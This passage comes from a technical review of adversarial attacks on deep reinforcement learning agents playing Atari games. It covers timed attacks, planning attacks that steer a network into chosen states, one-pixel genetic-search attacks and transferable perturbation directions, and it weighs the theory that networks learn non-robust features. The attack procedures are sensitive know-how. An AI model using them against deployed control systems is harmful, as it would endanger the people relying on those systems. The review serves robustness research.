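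They don't report what happens when an attacker disturbs a random quarter of the steps. Without that comparison, the attack's success may be partly because disturbing every step is excessive, whatever the timing. Kos and Song made a similar comparison in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, using an A3C network that played Pong. An A3C network outputs move probabilities and a value estimate, which predicts the discounted reward from the current state. Kos and Song attacked only when this estimate exceeded 1.4, which came to about 120 perturbations per game. Attacking every tenth frame, regardless of the estimate, took about 125 perturbations and did much less damage. Timing therefore matters, at least for that network.

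They also tried computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between. This did as much damage as computing a new one for every frame, so the attack that perturbed only every tenth frame must have been weak because it left most frames undisturbed.

The value estimate is a cruder guide to when to attack than the preference among actions, because it is high whenever reward is near, even if the next move makes no difference. In Pong, for example, it is high once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, when the agent will score whatever it does. Kos and Song aimed to disrupt the network when it was close to a reward, and this evidently worked well enough in Pong.

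Lin and colleagues found DQNs more vulnerable than A3C networks in most of the games, but not in Pong, where Huang and colleagues had found DQNs especially vulnerable. The two attacks differ in the size of the perturbation and the move they aim for, among other things, so the ranking of training algorithms may depend on the attack. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger players may be more robust, since A3C generally scores higher than DQN on Atari games. But in a later experiment on pixel attacks, described below, a network trained with A2C to play Space Invaders started with a higher score than the DQN and lost it faster as the attacker changed more pixels.

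### Leading the network to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues' other attack, the enchanting attack, tries to bring the game to a state that the attacker has picked in advance. It needs a model of the game as well as access to the network, so they train a video prediction model to generate the frame that would follow a given series of moves. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Sample 2,000 random sequences of $H$ moves and predict the final frame of each.
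2. Keep the 400 sequences whose final frames are closest to the target frame, and sample new sequences that resemble them. After a few rounds of this, take the best sequence as the plan.
3. Compute a perturbation that makes the network play the first move of the plan.
4. Observe the frame that actually results, and plan again from there.

Replanning at every step lets the attack recover when a perturbation fails or a prediction is wrong.

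To test the attack without choosing targets by hand, Lin and colleagues let the network play to some point in the game, saved the state, made $H$ random moves, and used the resulting state as the target. They restored the saved state and ran the attack. They repeated this from ten starting points per game, with $H$ between 1 and 120. When $H$ was below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games, against both DQN and A3C networks. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the video model predicts less accurately.

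An attempt counted as a success if the final frame was within a fixed pixel-by-pixel distance of the target frame. This measure is lenient because frames from the same game share a background, and an object as small as Pong's ball contributes very little to the distance. Lin and colleagues do not report how often an undisturbed network would have ended up within the limit, an omission that matters most at short horizons.

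The results in Seaquest and Chopper Command suggest that the difficulty of the enchanting attack is often in predicting the game rather than controlling the network's moves. The attack is therefore more useful for judging what an attacker could do than for learning how a DQN processes a frame.

### One pixel and six frames

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, limited both the number of pixels they changed and the number of frames they attacked. They tested networks trained by DQN and three other algorithms on six Atari games. They could query each network but not inspect it, so they had no gradients to guide them and used a genetic algorithm instead. The algorithm maintains ten candidate changes, each specifying the positions of a few pixels and their new brightness. It repeatedly keeps the best candidates and replaces the others with recombined and randomly altered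 versions of them, stopping when the network switches moves or after 400 trials.

To choose frames, Qu and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how evenly the softmax shares are spread:

$$\zeta(s) = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $m$ is the number of moves. Entropy is 1 when all the shares are equal and close to 0 when one move has nearly everything. The attacker strikes when it is low, which is much the same idea as striking when the preference is high. In Pong, the frames with low entropy show the ball near the paddle.

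In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out a wall of bricks, changing a single pixel cut the scores of all four networks by more than half. In Qbert, changing two pixels lowered the DQN's score from about 10,000 points to 0. In most of the games, changing four or fewer pixels removed nearly all of the score.

Qu and colleagues also limited the number of frames they attacked. Changing one pixel in an average of six frames out of 535 cut the Breakout DQN's score from 224 to 13.7. A Breakout player has five lives and loses one with each missed ball, so six frames is just over one per life.

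Qu and colleagues change few pixels, but they let each one take any brightness from black to white. A full change from black to white is about six times what Huang and colleagues' Euclidean limit allowed at ε = 0.001, though well within their L1 limit. Breakout's ball is about as small as Pong's, so one bright pixel could pass for a ball, like the fake one that Huang and colleagues' L1 attack drew. If the pixel instead lay somewhere irrelevant to play, it would be much stronger evidence of a non-robust feature. The search records the position of every pixel it changes, but Qu and colleagues don't compare those positions with the ball and the paddle.

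Their results also show that softmax shares are poorly suited to a DQN. In Pong and Seaquest, the DQN's score hardly changed until the entropy threshold was close to 1, because few of its frames fell below any lower threshold. Even the clear ranking in the first row of the table above, with Q-values of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.0, has an entropy of 0.81. The other three algorithms, PPO, A2C and ACKTR, train a network to output probabilities directly, so the same threshold selects many more of their frames. A DQN can therefore look robust to a timed attack because few of its frames are attacked.

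### Looking ahead for critical moments

The preference and the entropy both describe the network's output on a single frame. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that a threshold on such a measure does not account for an attack's long-term effect. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried to address this with their critical-point attack. It uses a learned model of the game to simulate every possible series of wrong moves over the next step or two, and measures how far each one takes the game from its normal course. For Pong and Breakout, that measure combines the distance between paddle and ball with the chance that the ball is about to get past. The attacker acts only when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold.

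Against A3C networks, disturbing two steps was enough to make the paddle miss the ball in both Pong and Breakout. The preference rule needed six steps in Pong and five in Breakout. Sun and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that picked both the moment and the wrong move. It needed three steps and had no built-in information about paddles or balls.

Other researchers look for critical moments without using the network's preferences. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) finds them from recordings of play alone. In Pong, interfering with the moves at those points did more harm than interfering at points chosen by earlier methods. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second program to mark a limited number of states where replacing the victim's move with a random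 one does the most harm. They study two-player contests in which the attacker controls the opponent and does not alter the victim's input, so the marked states show where the victim's choice of move matters most, not where it is vulnerable to changes in the screen image.

*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that selects both when to perturb and which inputs to perturb. It targets vulnerable states and also tries to lead the victim into them. In a preliminary experiment, concentrating a fixed amount of perturbation on particular inputs did more damage than spreading it evenly.

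Recent results suggest that limiting an attack to chosen moments still makes it less effective. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks on a Breakout DQN that normally scored 355.8. The fast gradient sign method reduced its score to 34.3, while Lin and colleagues' timed attack left it at 57.7. EDGE, which learns from recorded games which steps most affected the final score, left it at 43.3. He, Yu and colleagues attribute the timed attacks' weaker results to the difficulty of locating critical states. Their own attack, which computes each perturbation from the preceding frames and perturbations, reduced the score to 6.6.

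Computing the perturbations on a substitute network changed the order. The DQN then scored 68.3 points under the timed attack and 118.3 under the fast gradient sign method. This may have little to do with timing, because the two attacks can also differ in how they compute the perturbation and which move they aim for.

### Whether a strong preference marks a costly mistake

Timed attacks work best when the agent's preference among actions is strong, which suggests that Q-values track when a mistake would be serious. A successful attack is only indirect evidence, because its success depends on the stakes at that moment, how easily the perturbation changes the move, and how bad the new move is.

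Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measured the stakes directly, without disturbing any pixels. They stopped a game at some step $t$, replaced the network's next $n$ moves with random ones, and let it play on normally. Repeating this many times from the same point gives the average loss:

$$\text{criticality}(t,n) = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward with the network's own moves}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{reward with } n \text{ random moves from } t]$$

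Both terms count discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. Grushin and colleagues compared this loss with a version of Lin and colleagues' preference in Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. They tested networks trained by A3C and by APE-X, a version of DQN that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. For APE-X, they took the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values without first using a softmax to compress the values into shares.

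They describe the relationship as "noisy" and "weak", with errors in both directions. In Beamrider, replacing up to four of the A3C network's moves did almost no harm at many of the moments with the highest preferences. In Pong, the A3C network had middling preferences at some moments that turned out to be important, even though it was winning nearly every point. For APE-X in Pong, one or two random moves made little difference even where the preference was high.

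The preference still carries some information about danger. Grushin and colleagues looked at the moment just before the ship's destruction in Beamrider. The preference at that moment was among the top 5 per cent of all values in 22 per cent of cases for APE-X and 47 per cent for A3C. If preferences were unrelated to danger, the figure would be about 5 per cent. An attacker who can disturb a quarter of all steps only needs a measure that picks moments when a disturbance does damage more often than chance would.

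Grushin and colleagues also warn that the move a network ranks last may not be a bad one. This is a particular concern for DQNs because the training update adjusts only the Q-value of the move taken, and the program takes low-rated moves less and less often as training goes on. The Q-values of those moves may then be out of date, including the lowest one, which is used to calculate the preference.

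Random moves can also do harm after they end. In Pong, Grushin and colleagues saw the APE-X network lose one point during the random moves and another after they stopped. Some of the points lost in a timed attack may likewise come from positions that were rare in training, where the network plays badly even on undisturbed frames.

Sun and colleagues compared the preference with their own forecast of damage, and the two differed most clearly in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The forecast was highest near a corner, where a wrong turn of the wheel could cause a crash, while the preference was highest on a straight, where the car was earning the most reward but a single mistake did little harm. The timed attack had to disturb about 80 of 400 steps to have the same effect as the critical-point attack had by disturbing one. The TORCS network was trained by A3C, so the preference was a difference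 between probabilities rather than Q-values. In Pong and Breakout, the two measures rose and fell at similar times.

Studies of other kinds of system have found, by contrast, that agents are less confident when more is at stake. In *CARL* (2025), a method for training agents on tasks with many steps, critical states have clearly higher entropy because several actions look plausible and the outcome depends on which one the agent takes. *DiVeR* (2026) uses a similar signal for robots. The control network's candidate actions are close together while the arm moves through empty space and spread out just before it grasps an object. Qu and colleagues' rule would attack such systems at the wrong moments. The link between a strong preference and a costly mistake therefore seems to hold for well-trained players of simple games like Pong, where critical moments usually have one obviously right move,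 and may fail elsewhere.

### Which inputs produce the preference

Even in Pong, the timing of successful attacks doesn't show which parts of the screen the network uses. Suppose two DQNs have learned the game equally well, but one computes its Q-values from the ball's position and the other from a shortcut, a cue that always changes along with the ball in ordinary play. If the cue is reliable enough, the two networks will output the same Q-values on every ordinary frame.

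Their preferences will then be the same too, and since the attacker computes the preference from the undisturbed frame, the timing rule will select the same moments for both. A wrong move at any of those moments will also be equally harmful for both networks, because the harm depends on where the ball really is. For the same reason, experiments that replace moves, as Grushin and colleagues' did, can't distinguish the two networks.

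The perturbations needed to change the moves might differ, but studies of timed attacks on DQNs report scores, not which pixels were responsible. Qu and colleagues' pixel positions would be more informative, because a network that relied on the cue should be sensitive to pixels near it.

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) uses the spread of a state's Q-values to weight how critical that state is, and checks this weight by showing the Pong frames to which a DQN gives the highest and lowest values. These frames can confirm that the weight is high when different moves lead to very different rewards, but a viewer can't tell from them whether the ball or something that accompanies it raised the weight, because both appear in every frame of ordinary play.

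Tracing the Q-values back to particular inputs is more direct, but an input can have a large effect on the Q-values without affecting the choice of move. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of an irrigation system where pests reduce the harvest, and so lower the Q-value of every amount of water, but don't change how much water is best. In a DQN, an input like that would strongly affect the value estimate that Kos and Song used for timing, but would not affect the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values.

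To tell the two Pong networks apart, an experimenter has to separate the ball from the cue, for instance by altering the game so that the cue stays still while the ball moves. The network that uses the ball should keep playing well, and the one that uses the cue should start to miss.

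## The view that networks learn brittle features from the games

The cue that a network follows instead of the ball may be too faint for a person to see. An adversarial perturbation could then work by reversing this cue, and the network's error would come from using a pattern that had always been reliable in training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed this explanation for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Korkmaz later applied it to DQNs and argued that such patterns are part of the games themselves.

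### What makes a feature non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a classifier that sorts images into two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation δ from a permitted set Δ:

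$$\text{useful: }\;\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even when γ = 0, so worst-case perturbations make it point to the wrong label on average.

Suppose that images have 28,224 pixels, like a DQN's input. Every pixel is 0.001 brighter than average in images labelled +1 and 0.001 darker in images labelled −1, but each pixel also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Guessing the label from a single pixel succeeds 50.4 per cent of the time, while guessing from the average of all the pixels succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The average has a correlation of 0.86 with the label. An attacker can change that correlation to −0.86 by shifting every pixel by 0.002, about half a grey level, towards the other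 label's average.

Ordinary training does not penalize a network for using a feature like this, because the feature lowers the prediction error as much as any visible feature would. The same is true of the DQN update, which trains the network to predict future reward instead of a label.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

To show that classifiers learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained one on those features alone. They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a new class, added a small perturbation that made an already trained classifier choose that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the new training set would look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

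The fresh classifier was right 63.3 per cent of the time when the new classes were random, compared with 95.3 per cent after ordinary training and 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, each class was relabelled as one fixed other class, so that all dogs, for example, carried the label "frog". A classifier that learned from the visible features in that training set, such as dogs' ears, would call dogs frogs in the test, but the fresh classifier still scored 43.7 per cent. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to identify ordinary photographs.

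Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0 and 33.4 per cent. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to biomedical images.

The theory would also explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Networks that learn from similar data should pick up similar brittle features, so a perturbation that reverses a feature in one network should affect the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the harder version of the relabelled set. The original network's perturbations most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from that set.

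### Objections from image recognition

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the experiment can work without perturbations. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, to 63.1 per cent accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong. A new network trained on only these photographs, with the first network's wrong labels, reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the network that produced them and that the second network partly copies the first.

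Ilyas and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis, since copying a network whose features were useless would give a useless network. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the copied skill depends on invisible patterns. In the version with random labels, visible patterns contribute too. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributes at least 23.5 points of an 88 per cent accuracy to faint robust cues in the perturbations. The version with shifted labels is less exposed to this problem, because leaked cues would have to outweigh the plainly visible ones that train the network towards the wrong class.

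In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fool one network without changing the predictions of ten others. They fooled the attacked network 98.6 per cent of the time and a newly trained one 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 99.6 and 52.1 per cent for a standard iterated gradient attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the new classifier was 2.5 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs, which is below chance, compared with 23.7 per cent for the standard attack. These perturbations exploit quirks of one network and contain no useful information about the photographs.

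Nakkiran also made a network fragile on data with no brittle pattern to learn. Every image was almost uniformly black or almost uniformly white, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple linear rule for telling black from white withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A deep network trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer for almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel, because fitting the wrong labels had made its output too steep. A DQN may have a similar problem, because each of its training targets includes one of its own earlier estimates, which makes the target noisy.

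Ilyas and colleagues accept that bugs of this kind exist, and had already noted that vulnerability can have other causes. They argue that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features, since networks also learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer. Nakkiran also objects that the formal definition of non-robust features is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can write a second function that agrees with it on every real image but fails under a tiny perturbation, so every dataset has non-robust features. The definition is therefore informative only together with evidence that networks learn such features in training.

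Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind of perturbation is. They attacked one classifier and measured how much the same perturbation changed the average output of four others trained from different random weights. They then divided that change by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A ratio near 0 suggests a bug in the attacked network, and a ratio near 1 suggests that the perturbation changed features that all the networks use. The table gives the share of successful perturbations on CIFAR-10 with a ratio below 0.1.

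| Largest change per pixel | Share with a ratio below 0.1 (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 |
| 3/255 | 39.6 |
| 5/255 | 14.5 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 |

The smallest perturbations are mostly bugs, which matters for DQNs because they collapse under very small perturbations. A change of 0.001 to each of a DQN's 28,224 inputs has a Euclidean length of 0.168, and a change of 1/255 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph has a length of 0.217. The same length may mean different things in different tasks, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that the feature explanation applies to DQNs.

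Crawford and colleagues also treat transfer as the sign of a feature in the data. They justify this with evidence that networks trained from different random weights draw similar boundaries between classes. But their method would also count agreement as a feature if it came from the networks' shared design. The same doubt applies to DQNs.

Two other studies question what the shared patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues trained networks on images that contained only non-robust features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that learn without labels. On CIFAR-10, the least successful method retained 31 per cent of the accuracy it reached on ordinary images, compared with 79 per cent when the images contained only robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.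 They didn't test reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether the same patterns are useful to a DQN.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to how a network stores its features. A network can represent more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This does little harm on normal inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features so that their overlaps add up on a chosen target. In small test networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition was associated with greater vulnerability, and training against perturbations reduced superposition. The evidence for full-sized networks is weaker because Gorton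 and Lewis couldn't vary superposition directly in one.

They believe superposition can also explain transfer and the relabelling result, because a perturbation would contain traces of features that are useful in themselves. If so, a DQN's Q-values might depend only on balls and paddles and still collapse under a perturbation, because the network stores the ball and the paddle in overlapping directions.

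### Sensitive directions in Q-networks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, which Korkmaz presented at the AAAI conference in 2022, makes the fullest case that DQNs learn brittle features. An MDP, or Markov decision process, formally describes an environment by its states, actions and rewards. Each MDP in the paper is an Atari game.

The argument starts from sensitive directions. A natural definition would be a pattern of pixel changes that flips the chosen move when random noise of the same size doesn't. Korkmaz rejects it because the new move may be just as good. The definition uses the score instead. Let $R$ be the total discounted reward of a game. A pattern $v$ is a sensitive direction if, for some size ε > 0,

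$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{frames } s_t + \varepsilon v] \ll \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{frames } s_t] \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{frames } s_t + \varepsilon r] \approx \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{frames } s_t]$$

where $r$ is a random pattern of the same length as $v$.

Korkmaz proves that such directions exist in a linear model. Each move $a$ has a list of weights $w_a$, its score is the weighted sum $\langle w_a, s\rangle$, and the model plays the move with the highest score. The proof makes the following assumptions:

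- In an important group of states, the best move earns a reward of 1, and one particular move $b$ often earns 0.
- In those states, the best move's score exceeds every other score by at least $c$ and at most $d$.
- The weight lists have similar lengths and don't overlap much, so that $\langle w_a, w_b\rangle < \alpha \lVert w_b\rVert^2$ for some α below 1.

Then $w_b$ is itself a sensitive direction. Adding $\varepsilon w_b$ to the frame raises the score of $b$ by $\varepsilon\lVert w_b\rVert^2$ and raises any other score by less than α times as much. With $\varepsilon = 2d/\big((1-\alpha)\lVert w_b\rVert^2\big)$, the lead of any move over $b$ changes to

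$$\langle s + \varepsilon w_b,\; w_a - w_b\rangle \;<\; d - (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon\,\lVert w_b\rVert^2 \;=\; -d$$

so the model plays $b$ in every one of these states. A random pattern of the same length is almost at right angles to all the weight lists when there are many pixels. Its effect on the scores shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels, and the best move keeps its lead of about $c$.

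The proof explains why one fixed pattern can ruin many different frames, but it doesn't require $w_b$ to contain anything useful. If a pixel is black, with the value 0, in every frame of a game, it contributes nothing to any score, whatever its weight. Training a linear model changes each weight in proportion to its pixel's value, so this weight stays at its random starting value. An attacker who brightens the pixel makes that weight affect the scores. If the game has many black pixels, $w_b$ includes many of these untrained weights, which meet the definition of a sensitive direction even though they don't represent any feature of the game.

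The example fits a DQN only loosely, because a DQN's first layers reuse the same small filters across the whole frame. It is consistent with Hussenot and colleagues' finding that untrained DQNs were easier to steer than trained ones. Leftovers should differ between networks that start from different random weights, so a direction that harms many separately trained networks would be evidence against this explanation.

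### One direction for other frames and other games

Korkmaz trained double DQNs on six Atari games and computed directions with the Carlini–Wagner search and the elastic-net attack, which favours changes to fewer pixels. In one condition, the attacker computes a new direction for every frame. In another, it takes a single random frame from one play of the game, computes a direction there, and adds it to every frame of a different play. In the most demanding condition, the single frame comes from a different game altogether. Every direction $v$ gets the same Euclidean length κ before the attacker adds it to a frame $s_i$:

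$$s_i^{*} = s_i + \kappa\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert_2}$$

Korkmaz set κ so low that Gaussian noise of that length hardly affected the score. The results use a measure called impact:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{normal score} - \text{score under the perturbation}}{\text{normal score} - \text{score from always taking the worst move}}$$

An impact of 0 means no loss, and an impact of 1 means the network did as badly as if it had always picked the worst move. Each figure is an average over ten games.

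| Direction computed from | Method | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each frame anew | Elastic-net | 0.646 | 0.821 | 0.098 | 0.750 | 0.815 | 0.995 |
| Each frame anew | Carlini–Wagner | 0.694 | 0.876 | 0.038 | 0.646 | 0.334 | 1.000 |
| One frame, same game | Elastic-net | 0.764 | 0.961 | 0.612 | 0.980 | 0.517 | 1.000 |
| One frame, same game | Carlini–Wagner | 0.118 | 0.649 | 0.019 | 0.956 | 0.228 | 1.000 |
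| One frame, another game | Elastic-net | 0.496 | 0.816 | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.312 | 0.946 |
| One frame, another game | Carlini–Wagner | 0.022 | 0.919 | 0.304 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.966 |
| (none) | Gaussian noise | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.045 |

In five of the six games, an elastic-net direction from one frame of the same game did more damage than new directions for every frame. A direction from a game the network had never seen had an impact of 0.993 in CrazyClimber and 0.910 in JamesBond, while the impact of noise stayed below 0.08 in every game.

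Korkmaz also compared related networks in Pong. Directions computed on one variant of double DQN had an impact of 1.0 on all four variants tested, and directions from another game had an impact of at least 0.966. Some of the directions harmed networks trained to resist perturbations. Korkmaz adds, in a summary for Mila, a research institute in Montreal, that directions did not carry over better between games that look alike.

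Together, these results are serious evidence that networks learn brittle features from the games. Accidents of each network's own weights can't easily explain why a direction from one game does so much damage in another, just as they can't easily explain transfer between networks that play the same game. Neither the games' visual similarity nor small differences between the networks explain the transfer between games. Korkmaz concludes that the games contain correlated non-robust features and that DQNs learn them. This would also explain the transfer between training algorithms that Huang and colleagues found.

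The Carlini–Wagner rows are much less regular. Directions from another game had an impact of only 0.036 in CrazyClimber and 0.304 in JamesBond, and in BankHeist and TimePilot they did no more harm than noise. Korkmaz says the elastic-net attack finds sensitive directions more consistently. The table supports this, but if two games share a brittle feature, both methods should find it at least some of the time.

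### When the perturbation keeps producing the same move

A direction could lower the score without containing any feature, so Korkmaz also looked at which moves the perturbed networks made. If a direction contains a faint pattern that the network has learned to associate with going left, adding that pattern to many different frames should consistently make the network go left, whatever it would otherwise have done. Korkmaz points out that the lack of a consistent shift isn't evidence against a feature, because a real feature may favor different moves in different situations.

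For each frame of a perturbed game, Korkmaz compared the network's move with the one it would have made on the unaltered frame. When the move changed, it changed to one particular move in a fraction 0.708 of cases in CrazyClimber, 0.380 in BankHeist, 0.345 in JamesBond and 0.185 in TimePilot. In RoadRunner, two moves that both take the player left received 0.279 of the changes between them. An even spread would have given those two about 0.11, since RoadRunner has 18 moves, and would have given the favoured move in JamesBond no more than about 0.08.

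The CrazyClimber figure of 0.708 is the highest but probably not the best evidence. The perturbation left the climber stuck in one position, where almost any other move would probably have freed him, so much of the figure may come from counting nearly the same frame many times. JamesBond is more convincing because the moves the network would have made without the perturbation were about as varied as in a normal game, and the perturbation changed many different ones into the same move.

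JamesBond also shows why a single direction can do more damage than a new one for every frame. The new directions pushed the network towards a different move each time, and the impact was 0.098. The fixed direction kept producing a move that stopped the player jumping far enough to clear the obstacles, and the impact was 0.612. A high impact can therefore mean that repeating a move does more harm in that game, not that the network is more sensitive to that direction.

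A consistent shift is good evidence that the same pattern raises the same Q-value on many frames, but weaker evidence that the network learned the pattern from the game. In the linear model, adding $w_b$ produces move $b$ on every frame even if most of $w_b$ is left over from the random starting weights. Hussenot and colleagues could also make a mask for each possible move. If every consistent shift revealed a non-robust feature, a DQN would need to have learned one for each move, including moves it rarely plays.

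### Whether the directions belong to one network or to the game

Tekgul and Asokan looked for masks with the opposite property to the one Korkmaz reports. Tekgul and Asokan (2023), in *FLARE*, wanted to identify stolen copies of a trained game-playing network, so they needed a weakness that a copy would inherit and an independently trained network would not have. They searched for a single mask that changes one network's moves on many frames while leaving the moves of other networks with the same design unchanged. Their objective has one term for each aim:

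$$\max_{\lVert r\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;\; \mathcal{L}\big(\pi_V(s+r),\, \hat\pi_V(s)\big) \;-\; \mathcal{L}\big(\pi_i(s+r),\, \hat\pi_i(s)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the mask, $\pi_V$ is the original network, $\pi_i$ is an independent one and $\hat\pi$ is the move a network makes on the unaltered frame. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the perturbed output diverges from that move. The second term applies only to frames where the two networks would normally make the same move, and is averaged over several independent networks.

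The search succeeded in experiments with six networks trained on two Atari games. Stolen copies reacted to the masks exactly as the originals did, and the test never misidentified an independent network as a copy.

A pattern can therefore work across the frames of a game and still be specific to one network. This is the game-playing equivalent of Nakkiran's result, and it removes part of the support for the feature view, since a pattern that works across frames isn't necessarily a feature of the game. But Tekgul and Asokan designed their masks not to transfer between networks, so the masks don't show what an ordinary search finds. They also report that masks from searches for the smallest change made poor fingerprints, because nothing in such a search makes the result unique to one network. Korkmaz's directions come from searches of this type.

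The fixed patterns of Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues independently support Korkmaz's single-game results, and the group found that such patterns also work in two simulated robot tasks. The claim that the environments themselves contain the features depends mainly on Korkmaz's cross-game experiment. No other group seems to have repeated that experiment or published a direct reply to it.

### Other ways that two games could share a direction

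Korkmaz's networks had a lot in common apart from the games, since they all received four stacked grey frames and came from the same family of designs. The variants in the Pong comparison are also similar. Prioritised replay changes only which stored steps the training uses, and the dueling design splits the last layers in two but keeps the filters at the front. Directions could carry over because these filters respond strongly to certain textures in any game. Comparing these networks with ones that have a different front end, or that receive frames of a different size or in colour, would test this.

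Comparing the games by appearance suggests that similar-looking frames aren't the reason perturbations transfer between games. It doesn't rule out similar network designs as the reason, because the designs were alike for every pair of games.

Random noise is also a poor control for the structure of a perturbation. Gaussian noise spreads its length evenly over all 28,224 inputs, while the elastic-net attack concentrates it in fewer inputs. A perturbation confined to 20 inputs changes each of them about 38 times as much as one of the same length spread evenly, so the network may process it as a few small, bright objects. Many Atari games contain balls, bullets and other small objects that a good player must respond to. A network that had learned only sensible features might therefore react to such spots in every game, as Huang and colleagues' DQN reacted to a fake ball.

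This would explain why elastic-net directions from other games did far more harm than Carlini–Wagner directions in BankHeist, JamesBond, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. It doesn't explain RoadRunner, where the Carlini–Wagner direction did more, or Pong, where both had an impact near 1. One control would keep the size of every pixel change in a perturbation but shuffle the positions. If the shuffled version did as much damage, the harm would come from concentrated changes in general, not from a particular pattern. Another control would compute directions on an untrained network of the same design, which has learned nothing from any game.

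The feature view also does not easily explain why a direction computed in another game sometimes does more damage than one computed in the game itself. In JamesBond, the elastic-net direction from another game had an impact of 0.910, compared with 0.612 for one from JamesBond. For half of the games, Korkmaz found a direction from another game that did similar or greater damage, and reads this as a sign that the games' features are strongly correlated. But there is no obvious reason why a brittle feature learned from one game would matter more in another. The direction from the other game may instead have pushed the network towards a more harmful move.

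None of these alternatives has better direct evidence than Korkmaz's explanation, and several could be true at once. If the effect depends so much on the method and the pair of games, shared design can't fully explain it. Concentrated spots can't explain the Carlini–Wagner result in RoadRunner.

### Looking for the features in ordinary play

An experimenter could use the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues to test whether a sensitive direction $v$ is a useful feature. The feature is $f(s) = \langle v, s\rangle$, which measures how much of the pattern a frame already contains. The experimenter would record this number on thousands of unaltered frames and check whether it correlates with the reward that followed. If it does, the pattern is useful in the formal sense, and the known collapse under perturbation shows that it is brittle. If the number hardly varies in ordinary play, as with the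 pixel that is always black, the direction is a blind spot and not something the network uses. Korkmaz measured how the networks reacted to the patterns and later mapped the pixels to which a network is most sensitive, but neither measurement shows whether the patterns predict reward.

If a network relies on brittle features, they should sometimes mislead it even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test photographs on which robustly trained image classifiers do better than standard ones, and presents them as cases where non-robust features mislead the standard classifiers. A similar search through recorded games could find frames on which an ordinary DQN blunders and a robustly trained one doesn't.

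The most telling test would be the relabelling experiment itself. Korkmaz's paper doesn't include one, and nobody seems to have published one for a value network. It could run as follows:

1. Record the frames that a trained DQN sees during play.
2. Assign each move a substitute with a different effect, for instance up for down, and perturb each frame until the DQN chooses the substitute for its usual move.
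3. Train a new network to output the substitute move when it sees the perturbed frame.
4. Let the new network play the unaltered game.

A new network that learned from the visible objects would move up when it should move down, and would lose. If the new network played better than chance, the perturbations would have to contain patterns that help to choose good moves. The substitute actions must have different effects from the originals. If "right" were swapped with "right with fire", the network could still learn mostly correct moves from the visible objects, which would make the test too easy.

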